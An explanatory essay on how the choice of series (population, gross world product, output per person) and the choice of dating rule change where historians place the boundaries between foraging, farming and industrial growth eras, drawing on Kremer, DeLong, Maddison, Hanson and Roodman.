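# Which quantity should date the eras of economic growth: population, output, income, energy or information processing

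## Growth modes, doubling times and rules for dating a change

Economic historians and forecasters often divide the human past into a few long eras, each with its own pace of growth. The usual eras are foraging, which began some two million years ago, farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and industry, which began a few centuries ago. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15.

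Those speeds do not all measure the same thing. The foraging figure counts people, while the industrial figure counts goods and services, and world population has never doubled in anything like 15 years. Both the pace of an era and the date at which it starts depend on the quantity that a historian chooses to plot. There are five main candidates:

- World population is the number of people alive, a natural choice for the long stretches when extra output mostly turned into extra people.
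- Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year, after adjustment for inflation.
- Output per person is GWP, or one country's product, divided by population.
- Energy capture is all the energy that people take from their surroundings as food, fuel, animal power, wind, water and electricity.
- Information-processing capacity is the amount of computation that brains and machines can perform per second.

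### Steady growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then the same however large it already is. NSTA's *Exponential growth and doubling time* explains the rule of 70, which approximates the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth rate. (The 70 is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up.) Growth of 2% a year means a doubling every 35 years, and growth of 0.1% a year means one every 700. Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* shows world output per person rising from just above $11,000 in 1994 to around $21,000 in 2024, which is about 2.1% a year, or a doubling every 33 years.

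A growth mode is a long period in which a chosen quantity grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. On a logarithmic chart it looks like a straight line, and the boundary between two eras looks like a bend. Any two points yield an average doubling time, even if growth between them was not constant. World population was about 4 million 12,000 years ago and is now some 2,000 times larger, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). That makes 11 doublings, or one every 1,100 years. But this average fits neither the first millennium AD nor the period from 1950 to 1973. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that population grew by about 0.01% a year in the first, which means thousands of years per doubling, and by 1.93% a year in the second, which means 36 years.

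History may also have no distinct growth modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky contrasts such modes with continuous acceleration, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Karnofsky considers the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration, but allows that better data might show a mixture. If growth accelerated smoothly, any boundary between eras would be drawn for convenience.

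### Output is people times output per person

Three of the five quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) defines GDP per capita as GDP divided by population, so for the world as a whole:

GWP = population × output per person

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and it follows that growth rates add:

growth of GWP = growth of population + growth of output per person

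This is exact for continuous growth rates and very nearly right for yearly percentages. Maddison's estimates show it at work.

| Period | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) | GWP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.82 |
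| 1950–1973 | 1.93 | 2.92 | 4.90 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 3.05 |

After 1500 the growth rate of GWP doubled, entirely because population grew faster. Output per person kept growing at 0.05% a year. After 1820 the growth rate of output per person rose about tenfold, while that of population rose by only half. Population data can therefore show a break around 1500 that is missing from output per person, and GWP shows both changes. Maddison warns that the figures before 1820 are less well documented and rely more on conjecture.

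Maddison writes in *The World Economy* that growth before 1820 was largely "extensive", meaning that most of it went to support a larger population, and that growth since then has been more "intensive". A total such as GWP doesn't distinguish between the two, because doubling the population at the same income per person raises it as much as doubling income per person with the same population. This is a defect if the question is about how much each person produces, but not if it is about the scale of human activity.

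Averages raise a further problem, because a world average can stand still while the leading economy pulls away. The frontier is the country or region with the highest output per person at a given date. Among the countries in Maddison's tables it was Italy in 1500, at $1,100 (in 1990 prices), and the Netherlands in 1700, at $2,130. The frontier thus nearly doubled in two centuries, while the world average went from $566 to $615. (Part of the frontier's rise is a handover from one country to another, so it does not describe the experience of any single population.)

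The two can disagree about recent history too. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* treats GWP and frontier output per person separately. It reports that growth in both sped up over the past 10,000 years and over the past 300, and describes growth since about 1900 as roughly constant. Maddison's figures support the claim of constant growth much better for frontier output per person than for GWP. In the United States, which was at or near the frontier throughout, output per person grew between 1.6% and 2.5% a year in every period after 1870, while GWP growth ranged from 1.8% to 4.9%.

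Finally, some of the candidates are stocks and others are flows. A stock is an amount at one moment and a flow is an amount over a period, a distinction that the UN Statistics Division (2025) builds into the international rules for national accounts. Population is a stock, and for dating purposes so is the combined computing speed of all existing machines. GWP and total energy capture are yearly flows. The difference hardly matters while growth is steady, because a stock and the yearly additions to it grow at the same rate. It does matter at a break in growth. Suppose a stock of machines grows by 2% a year, nobody scraps any, and the factories then double their yearly production. The flow of new machines jumps by 100% at once, but the stock's growth rate only rises from 2% to 4%, so someone watching the flow would date the change earlier.

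### Two rules for dating a boundary

Even after choosing a quantity, a historian needs a rule for dating the change from one growth mode to the next, because new modes start small. The first farmers were far outnumbered by foragers, so for a long time their faster growth barely affected the total.

The crossover rule dates the boundary to when the new, faster-growing part becomes larger than the old part. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses this rule for past eras, listing the date each mode "began to dominate". The growth-rate rule dates the boundary to when the growth rate of the whole first leaves its earlier range. Hanson comes close to this second rule when he imagines a future mode that first noticeably affects growth in 2041.

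A made-up economy shows how far apart the two dates can be. Its old sector doubles every 1,000 years, or grows 0.07% a year, and its new sector doubles every 20 years, or grows 3.5% a year. The total grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each sector. If *s* is the new sector's share, total growth is (1 − *s*) + 50*s* times the old rate, because the new sector grows 50 times as fast as the old one. Total growth is therefore double the old rate when *s* is 1/49, or about 2%.

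At that point the old sector is still 48 times the size of the new one. The ratio of new to old doubles every 20.4 years, slightly more than 20 because the old sector is also growing, and it has to double about 5.6 times to go from 1/48 to 1. The crossover therefore comes 114 years after total growth has doubled.

| Years from crossover | New sector's share | Growth of the total (% a year) | Doubling time of the total |
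|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 0.1% | 0.07 | 948 years |
| −114 | 2% | 0.14 | 500 years |
| −50 | 15% | 0.59 | 117 years |
| 0 | 50% | 1.77 | 39 years |
| +50 | 85% | 2.94 | 24 years |
| +100 | 97% | 3.36 | 21 years |

Two historians with the same perfect data could thus date the same boundary more than a century apart. The gap depends mostly on the new sector's doubling time, because it takes several doublings for the sector to grow from noticeable to dominant. With Hanson's round doubling times of 250,000 years for foraging and 900 years for farming, the same calculation gives a gap of about 7,300 years. If the doubling time fell from 15 years to one month, the gap would be under eight months.

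Each rule is hard to apply to real data. The crossover rule requires splitting the economy into an old part and a new part, and no statistical office records that split. Hanson infers it by fitting curves to the total, and the results can look odd. An early version of the paper had industry starting to dominate only in 2019. Hal Finney, a reader on a mailing list, asked whether agriculture could still be bigger than industry. In the reply *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) promised to look into that and explained that growth in the middle of a transition runs at only half its final rate (1.77% against an eventual 3.5% in the table's crossover row). Hanson accepts in the paper that the date makes sense only if the "old" part includes much of the economy outside farming. That makes the model defensible, but "old" and "new" then refer to fitted curves with no clear counterpart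 among actual industries.

The growth-rate rule has the advantage of needing only the total, but someone has to decide how large a departure counts. In the example, requiring growth to rise by 50% gives a date 135 years before the crossover, while requiring it to triple gives a date 93 years before. Growth also fluctuates in historical data. Maddison's population totals imply growth of 0.10% a year for 1000–1500, 0.24% in the sixteenth century, 0.08% in the seventeenth and 0.46% from 1700 to 1820. Growth thus rises above its earlier rate after 1500, falls below it in the seventeenth century, and rises above it again after 1700. Either 1500 or 1700 is defensible unless the rule also specifies how long a departure has to last.

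### Why forecasters care about the dates

If the past contains several jumps to a faster mode, it is natural to ask whether another is coming, and the past jumps are then the main evidence about when it would come and how fast it would be. Hanson's method treats them as a small sample. In the IEEE Spectrum article, each new mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, and a further jump of that size would leave the world economy doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives three weeks and three months. The shorter range fits better with the 6.3 years that Hanson's earlier paper estimates for industry once its transition is complete.)

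Roodman (2026) fits a single accelerating process, rather than separate modes, to the history of GWP, and the fit implies an explosion of output, with a median year of 2047. This approach doesn't require dating any era boundaries, but it depends as heavily as the mode-based forecasts on GWP being the right series.

Hanson's method gives quite different answers for output and population. With industry, the doubling time of output fell from 900 years to 15, a factor of 60. World population at its fastest in Maddison's table doubled every 36 years, only 25 times as fast as the farming population, which Hanson also says doubled every 900 years. If the next jump matched the last one in each series, output would double every three months and population about every year and a half.

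The predicted timing of the next transition is just as sensitive to the choice of series. Hanson suggests that each era might last for a similar number of doublings, counts seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and concludes that the next transition may already be overdue. In the two-sector example, the choice of dating rule changes such a count by only about one doubling, but the choice of series makes a large difference. On Maddison's figures, GWP doubled 5.7 times from 1820 to 2001, output per person 3.2 times and population 2.6 times. By 2001, industry had therefore nearly matched farming's seven doublings if measured by output, but was less than halfway there if measured by population.

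## World population

The case for dating eras by population rests on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that people multiply until food runs short. If he was right, a society that learns to grow more food ends up with more people at roughly the same standard of living, and the number of people indicates how productive their methods were. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state the central hypothesis that before industrialization, better technology raised income per person only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population.

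### The Malthusian argument and where it breaks down

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turns the theory into a small model. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output *Y* then depends on the level of technology *A* and the population *p*:

Y = A × p^α, with α between 0 and 1

Income per person is *Y*/*p*, or A × p^(α − 1), which falls as population rises. Kremer also assumes that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it, and that this happens fast enough to keep income close to ȳ. Setting income equal to ȳ and solving for population gives:

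p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

Land's share of output is 1 − α, and Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of it. At that value the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people, and a 26% improvement is enough to double the population. Even if the theory holds perfectly, population therefore shows when people became more productive but exaggerates the size of the increase.

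The assumption of fixed land did not hold while people were still spreading into empty continents, and Kremer suggests that new settlement may have added to growth before 200 BC. The assumption that population adjusts quickly failed as technology sped up, because a population can only grow so fast. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose.

The most thorough failure was that richer people stopped having more children. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Kremer cites several explanations, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children. He also cites a survey of studies in which population growth rises with income in poor societies but fertility falls with income in recent, richer ones. After the transition, population stops tracking productive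 ability and can move in the opposite direction.

### A series a million years long

Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century, so any long population series consists mostly of estimates. Kremer combined several sources into one series. The figures for years before 10,000 BC come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and later ones come mainly from the United Nations. The doubling times below are calculated from Kremer's figures.

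| Interval | Population (millions) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 0.125 to 1 | 233,000 |
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 1 to 3.3 | 158,000 |
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.3 to 5.3 (Deevey) | 22,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 1,200 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 280 |
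| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 117 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 79 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 37 |

The doubling time in the first row is close to Hanson's 250,000 years for the foraging economy. Under the growth-rate rule, the clearest break comes around 5000 BC, when the doubling time falls from 15,500 years to about 1,200. This is about 3,000 years after the usual date for the start of farming. Growth was uneven within the farming era, since population took nearly three times as long to double in the first millennium AD as in the millennium before it.

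Deevey puts world population at 86.5 million in 4000 BC, compared with McEvedy and Jones's 7 million. By Deevey's estimates, population doubled every 1,000 years from 8000 to 4000 BC, and then only every 6,400 years until AD 1. Using these estimates would move the boundary back to 8000 BC and put the civilisations of Egypt, Mesopotamia and classical Greece in a long slowdown.

### Growth that rises with the number of people

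Kremer was less interested in eras than in acceleration. Once someone has invented the plough, any number of people can use the idea without using it up, so the cost of an invention does not depend on how many benefit. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. Kremer therefore lets technology grow at a rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Combined with the Malthusian equation, this gives:

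growth rate of population = g × p/(1 − α)

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to population itself. Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate in each of 37 intervals on population at the start of the interval. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure depends heavily on the large movements of the last two centuries, and it falls to 62% when Kremer gives long intervals more weight. But growth also rose with population before the industrial period, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600 in Kremer's series.

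A second test compares five regions that rising seas separated around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Larger regions presumably started with more people, so the model predicts faster progress there. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, while the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer also ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area, and calculates a 1 in 120 probability of that match arising by chance. This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and large regions differ from small ones in more than population. The calibrated model also predicts a density of only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated 0.36.

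Growth in proportion to population has a strange consequence, which is that the doubling time halves with every doubling. The doublings crowd together, and population reaches infinity at a finite date *T*:

p(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant

At any moment, the next doubling takes half the time left until *T*. Such a date exists whenever the growth rate rises as a power of population, and proportionality only determines how fast the date approaches.

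Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted almost exactly this curve in a 1960 paper in *Science*. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and reasoned that people who can communicate form coalitions against nature, and that these coalitions become more effective as they grow. Their best fit for *T* was 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They called this date doomsday, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

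The curve predicted world population well for a surprisingly long time. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the two diverged around 2000. World population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, according to the United Nations count in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), while the curve's value for that day is 45 billion.

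The predicted doomsday date passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) uses UN projections to put growth at 0.83% for the year, a rate that would double the population in 84 years. Kremer's regression line implies growth of more than 4% at that population, though his fuller model, which includes the demographic transition, does predict an eventual slowdown.

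World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Measured by population, the industrial mode has therefore been slowing for 63 years. It was probably never a mode in the strict sense, because growth climbed for two centuries and then fell, without settling at any one rate for long. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, only a quarter above today's level. It gives an 80% probability that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. If the projection is right, population will not complete the doubling implied by its current growth rate.

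### How much of the early series is evidence

The recent slowdown is well documented, but most of the series is not. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind Kremer's result, along with several archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed before. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, the period in which farming spread, ultimately derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel found very little support for a long-standing trend of population growth rising with population size, and concluded that a one-off acceleration around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

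*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates. For some places they worked backwards from the first census, which is sound when there are records of births, deaths and migration, but usually there were none. They then assigned similar growth rates to places they thought similar, and about 35% of countries have the same rate for AD 1 to 1000. They also estimated how many people a given kind of economy could support. They are frank about all this, and write that there is almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, yet they give population totals for both at much earlier dates.

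McEvedy and Jones estimate world population in AD 1 at 170 million, and they defend the figure partly on the ground that it fits better on an exponentially rising curve. Anyone who finds such a curve in the data is therefore partly finding McEvedy and Jones's own assumption. Other estimates are much higher. Kremer's appendix lists 256 million for AD 14 from the economist Colin Clark and 300 million for AD 1 from the demographer John Durand.

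Whether population growth sped up or slowed down after AD 1 depends on the estimate for that year. If there were 170 million people, population doubled every 1,850 years over the preceding ten millennia and every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If there were 255 million, the doubling times were 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point about AD 1 in a reply to Garfinkel, and accepted that the figures up to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he argued that after losing one data point, people should mostly return to what they found plausible beforehand. A model of three separate exponentials needs more parameters than one of continuous, noisy acceleration, so it should start with a lower probability. It also fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data. In Christiano's view, people take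 the three-era model seriously mainly because of folk history about revolutions, which is no more rigorous than the population estimates that Garfinkel rejects.

This seems right for forecasting, since a forecaster has to start from some prior. It helps much less with dating, because a prior about the shape of growth can't establish whether a change came in 8000 BC or 5000 BC.

Kremer anticipated some of the criticism and argued that any bias in the estimates would hide acceleration, not create it. McEvedy and Jones seem to have imagined population rising after a great invention such as agriculture and then levelling off, rather than accelerating continuously. Filling gaps with exponential curves would also hide acceleration. This is a fair defence of Kremer's regression, but it makes the estimates less useful for dating the farming era. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that farming caused a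 jump in population, the jump in their figures is not independent evidence for one.

Other series are a weaker check than they seem because they are not fully independent. Guinnane reports that Maddison relied extensively on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, and that the HYDE database, a widely used source for historical population, also draws on them. Our World in Data's *World population growth* uses HYDE, and DeLong (1998) uses Kremer's population figures to estimate world output.

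### Whether a farming boundary survives

Radiocarbon dates allow prehistoric population growth to be estimated with less guesswork. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dated finds from each century should roughly follow the number of people. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They converted each date into a range of likely calendar years, added up the ranges and corrected for the loss of older material over time. They estimated that the foraging population grew by 0.041% a year from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, with an error of 0.003 percentage points.

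European societies that were farming, or taking up farming, grew at about the same rate, 0.04% a year, as did populations in Australia and in North America as a whole. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate. They suggest that the global climate or something in human biology regulated it instead.

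Skeletons from cemeteries appear to contradict this, since they suggest that the move to farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. But small differences in fertility matter at such low growth rates. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would double that rate. Two extra births would have caused a population explosion unless deaths rose almost as much. Farming may therefore have brought a burst of growth that lasted until mortality caught up. Similarly, in the Malthusian relation between technology and population, a single improvement in technology raises population to a new level and then stops adding to growth. Such a burst is not a new growth mode, although in Kremer's full model the larger population would then invent faster, and so grow faster, than before.

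Regional studies do find bursts of population growth, but the bursts don't always follow the start of farming. In Britain and Ireland, the number of radiocarbon dates rises sharply around 4000 BC, just as cereal farming arrives. In eastern North America, Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel found that population nearly doubled some 6,900 years ago and kept growing fast until 5,200 years ago, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). People there domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago, so domestication cannot have caused the growth.

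There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Researchers who use the method admit that it has many potential sources of error, according to Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*. Christiano doubts that it can track growth across a change in how people live, because farmers and foragers leave different things behind. If a farming village produces fewer datable finds per person than a series of camps, the method will miss part of the growth that farming caused. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado had also arrived on their continent fairly recently, and some of their population growth may have come from filling empty land.

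Zahid and colleagues cite the HYDE world population estimates, compiled by Goldewijk and colleagues, as an independent check on the 0.04% growth rate. The estimates don't rely on radiocarbon, but they draw on McEvedy and Jones, so the steady growth they show may be partly an assumption.

There is still some kind of boundary, because growth of 0.04% a year cannot have gone on for very long. At that rate, a population of a billion in 1800 implies only a handful of humans 50,000 years ago, so earlier growth must have been far slower on average, whatever the exact numbers. Even if there were only 10,000 people 200,000 years ago and 4 million in 10,000 BC, population doubled about every 22,000 years in between, less than a tenth as fast as afterwards.

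The date of the change is much less certain. Our World in Data's estimates of world population before 10,000 BC are often well under one million, far below Deevey's 3.3 million for 25,000 BC. If the true figure for 25,000 BC was 500,000, population doubled every 5,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, and growth had sped up long before farming began. The radiocarbon evidence fits a change near the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago, when the climate became warmer and more stable. In that case, foragers and farmers would both belong to the faster era.

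Christiano regards farming as the one transition with a good theoretical case for a break, because people could steadily increase the food they grew but not the food they found. The crossover rule is based on this kind of two-sector economy, and could in principle date a farming era even if the foraging population grew just as fast for a time. But that would require knowing how many people lived by each method, and existing estimates can't reliably establish even the total population.

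## Gross world product

Output avoids the main defect of population as a measure, because a richer world produces more even if its people have fewer children. But nobody recorded world output for most of history. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which joins recent official statistics to Maddison's historical estimates, begins in AD 1, thousands of years after the first farms. To cover the change from foraging to farming, a historian has to estimate output from population.

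What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth with "something close to best practice" techniques, one by Maddison and one by the economist Bradford DeLong, whose series goes back to one million BC.

### Turning people into output

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. He used Maddison's income estimates for the years after 1820 and inferred earlier incomes from population growth, assuming a Malthusian relationship between the two. He based this relationship on the period from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 prices.

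The figure for AD 1 shows how this works. In Kremer's figures, population was growing by about 0.055% a year, averaged over three neighbouring intervals, and 0.055 times $1,165 is $64. In DeLong's table, a population that is hardly growing has an income of about $340 per person. Adding the $64 gives an income of $404 per person in AD 1, and multiplying that by 170 million people gives a GWP of $69 billion.

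Almost all the growth in the early part of the GWP series is population growth. Between one million BC and 1800, GWP doubled 13.9 times, and population accounts for 12.8 of those doublings. The rest comes from income, which DeLong calculated mostly from population growth. GWP starts growing much faster after 5000 BC because Kremer's population estimates do, so this acceleration is not independent evidence of a farming boundary. GWP also exaggerates such changes slightly, since faster population growth raises both the number of people and their estimated income.

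Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a draft that appeared again in 2026, doubts that the shortcut means much. DeLong takes a relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions and applies it to a period when the world wasn't escaping them. The results also matched poorly with the estimates Maddison later published for earlier years. Maddison has income falling from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. DeLong has it rising from $404 to $494 and then to $512 over the same periods.

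DeLong offered an alternative series in which income stays constant until 1500. When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014 as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he wrote that it was time for an update because his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

Roodman's own series starts in 10,000 BC with a simpler calculation:

4 million people × $400 a year = $1.6 billion

The $400 is Maddison's figure for subsistence. Roodman takes incomes for AD 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards mainly from Maddison, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As he points out, this assumption fails after the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose because there were fewer people to share the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. His figures before AD 1 are still population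 multiplied by an income per person of between $400 and $467, so they can't confirm a farming boundary either.

### An allowance for new goods

DeLong has three GWP series, and the one he calls "preferred" adjusts for the benefits of new kinds of goods. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard measures greatly understate growth because they ignore these benefits. DeLong agreed, and wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on things that people already made before 1800.

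To put a number on this, he turned to models in which real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods. By his estimate, about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four, a choice he describes as somewhat arbitrary. A second series, which he calls "ex-Nordhaus", omits the adjustment. (Chain-weighting, the usual method in modern national accounts, doesn't include any such multiplier for variety.)

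DeLong's tables imply that he spread the fourfold increase evenly over the two centuries to 2000. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. The doubling times below are calculated from his figures.

| Interval | Population (years) | GWP without new goods (years) | "Preferred" GWP (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 15,500 | 10,700 | 10,700 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
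| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 570 | 650 | 650 |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,560 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| 1000–1500 | 730 | 680 | 680 |
| 1500–1800 | 280 | 190 | 190 |
| 1800–1900 | 117 | 60 | 38 |
| 1900–1950 | 79 | 36 | 26 |
| 1950–2000 | 38 | 18 | 15 |

The adjustment for the quality and variety of goods creates much of the break at 1800. In the preferred series, growth jumps from 0.6% a year in 1750–1800 to 1.4% in 1800–1850. Without the adjustment, it rises only to 0.75%, and the larger acceleration comes after 1850. Roodman rejects the adjustment because quality and variety also improved in many places between 800 and 1800. An adjustment that starts in 1800 can't help to show that a new era began then, though Nordhaus's argument may well be right.

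### Hanson's sum of exponentials

Hanson prefers output to population because wealth has grown faster than population in the last century or two, so population is no longer a good guide to what humanity can do. Output, valued at market prices, measures how well people, technology and capital together supply what people value.

Hanson used DeLong's preferred series but replaced the population estimates for years before 10,000 BC. He put about 10,000 people in two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman objects to both figures. The genetic evidence concerns only the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the total population. The half million seems to be an arithmetic mistake in Hanson's source, which assumes 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres. Those figures give 9.65 million people, which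 is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC and, if right, would mean there was no steady foraging mode.

Hanson's first model treats GWP as the sum of several economies, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. He chose the sizes and growth rates that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of GWP, so that a 10% miss counts equally in every era. The paper went through several versions, and Hanson revised it substantially in October 2000. The version of 3 May 2000 has these results for a sum of four terms:

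| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Doublings of GWP due to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson has no explanation for the third mode. It seems to be there only because growth sped up gradually between farming and industry, and a sum of just the farming and industry terms would switch from one to the other too abruptly. Leaving it out makes the fit visibly much worse.

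The model is also hard to take literally. An industrial economy that had always doubled every 15 years, and overtook the rest of the economy in 1903, would have produced one dollar of output a year in about 1320. Roodman notes that the model implies every later mode was already growing, in amounts too small to notice, among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Hanson mentions a more plausible mechanism, in which a new mode cannot begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, the exponential curves describe a mode only once it is under way and should not be extended back to its origins.

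### A gradual changeover to industry

The second model removes the need for an unidentified mode by letting the old and new economies interact. It combines them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

GWP = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one, and the power *a* controls how abruptly one gives way to the other. If *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If *a* is very large, GWP simply equals whichever mode is larger, so growth switches suddenly. If *a* is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the change is gradual. Hanson combined three modes this way, again in the version of 3 May 2000:

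| Mode | Doubling time | Overtook the old mode | Doublings of GWP due to it | Power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson finds the high power for farming plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. By contrast, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

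Hanson prefers the CES model, although it does not fit much better than the sum. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Both models have the same number of adjustable parameters. The data therefore provide little basis for choosing between 1903 and 2020 as the date when industry took over.

The two dating rules also give very different results for these formulas. Under the crossover rule, the models agree on farming to within 160 years, but total growth first reaches double the hunting rate in about 11,600 BC in the sum model and about 7900 BC in the CES model. For industry, the models roughly agree on when the acceleration began, with growth reaching double the farming rate in about 1500 in one and 1540 in the other, but their crossover dates, which mark when industry took over, are far apart.

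### Did industry take over in 2020?

In 2020, the takeover date, GWP's growth rate is the average of the old mode's 0.08% a year and the new mode's 11%. This is not the date when industry began to supply more than half of world output, because the CES formula doesn't simply add the two modes. When they are equal, GWP is 2^(1/*a*) times as large as either of them. For an ordinary sum this is 2, so each supplies half. With a power of 0.094 it is about 1,600, because nearly all output comes from the combination of the two.

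Hanson's parameters make the date testable. They imply that gross world product grew by about 1.1% a year in 1800, 2.5% in 1900 and 5.5% in 2020, and that growth will reach 7.7% in 2100 and eventually 11%. World output should now be doubling about every 12 years.

Gross world product (GWP) is growing well below the 5.7% a year that the CES model implies for 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Current growth is closer to 3% if output per person is still growing at 2.1% a year, its average since 1994, and population at this year's 0.83%. At that pace, GWP doubles about every 24 years. Hanson's data include DeLong's allowance for new goods, so a fair comparison adds 0.7 percentage points, which raises current growth to about 3.6%.

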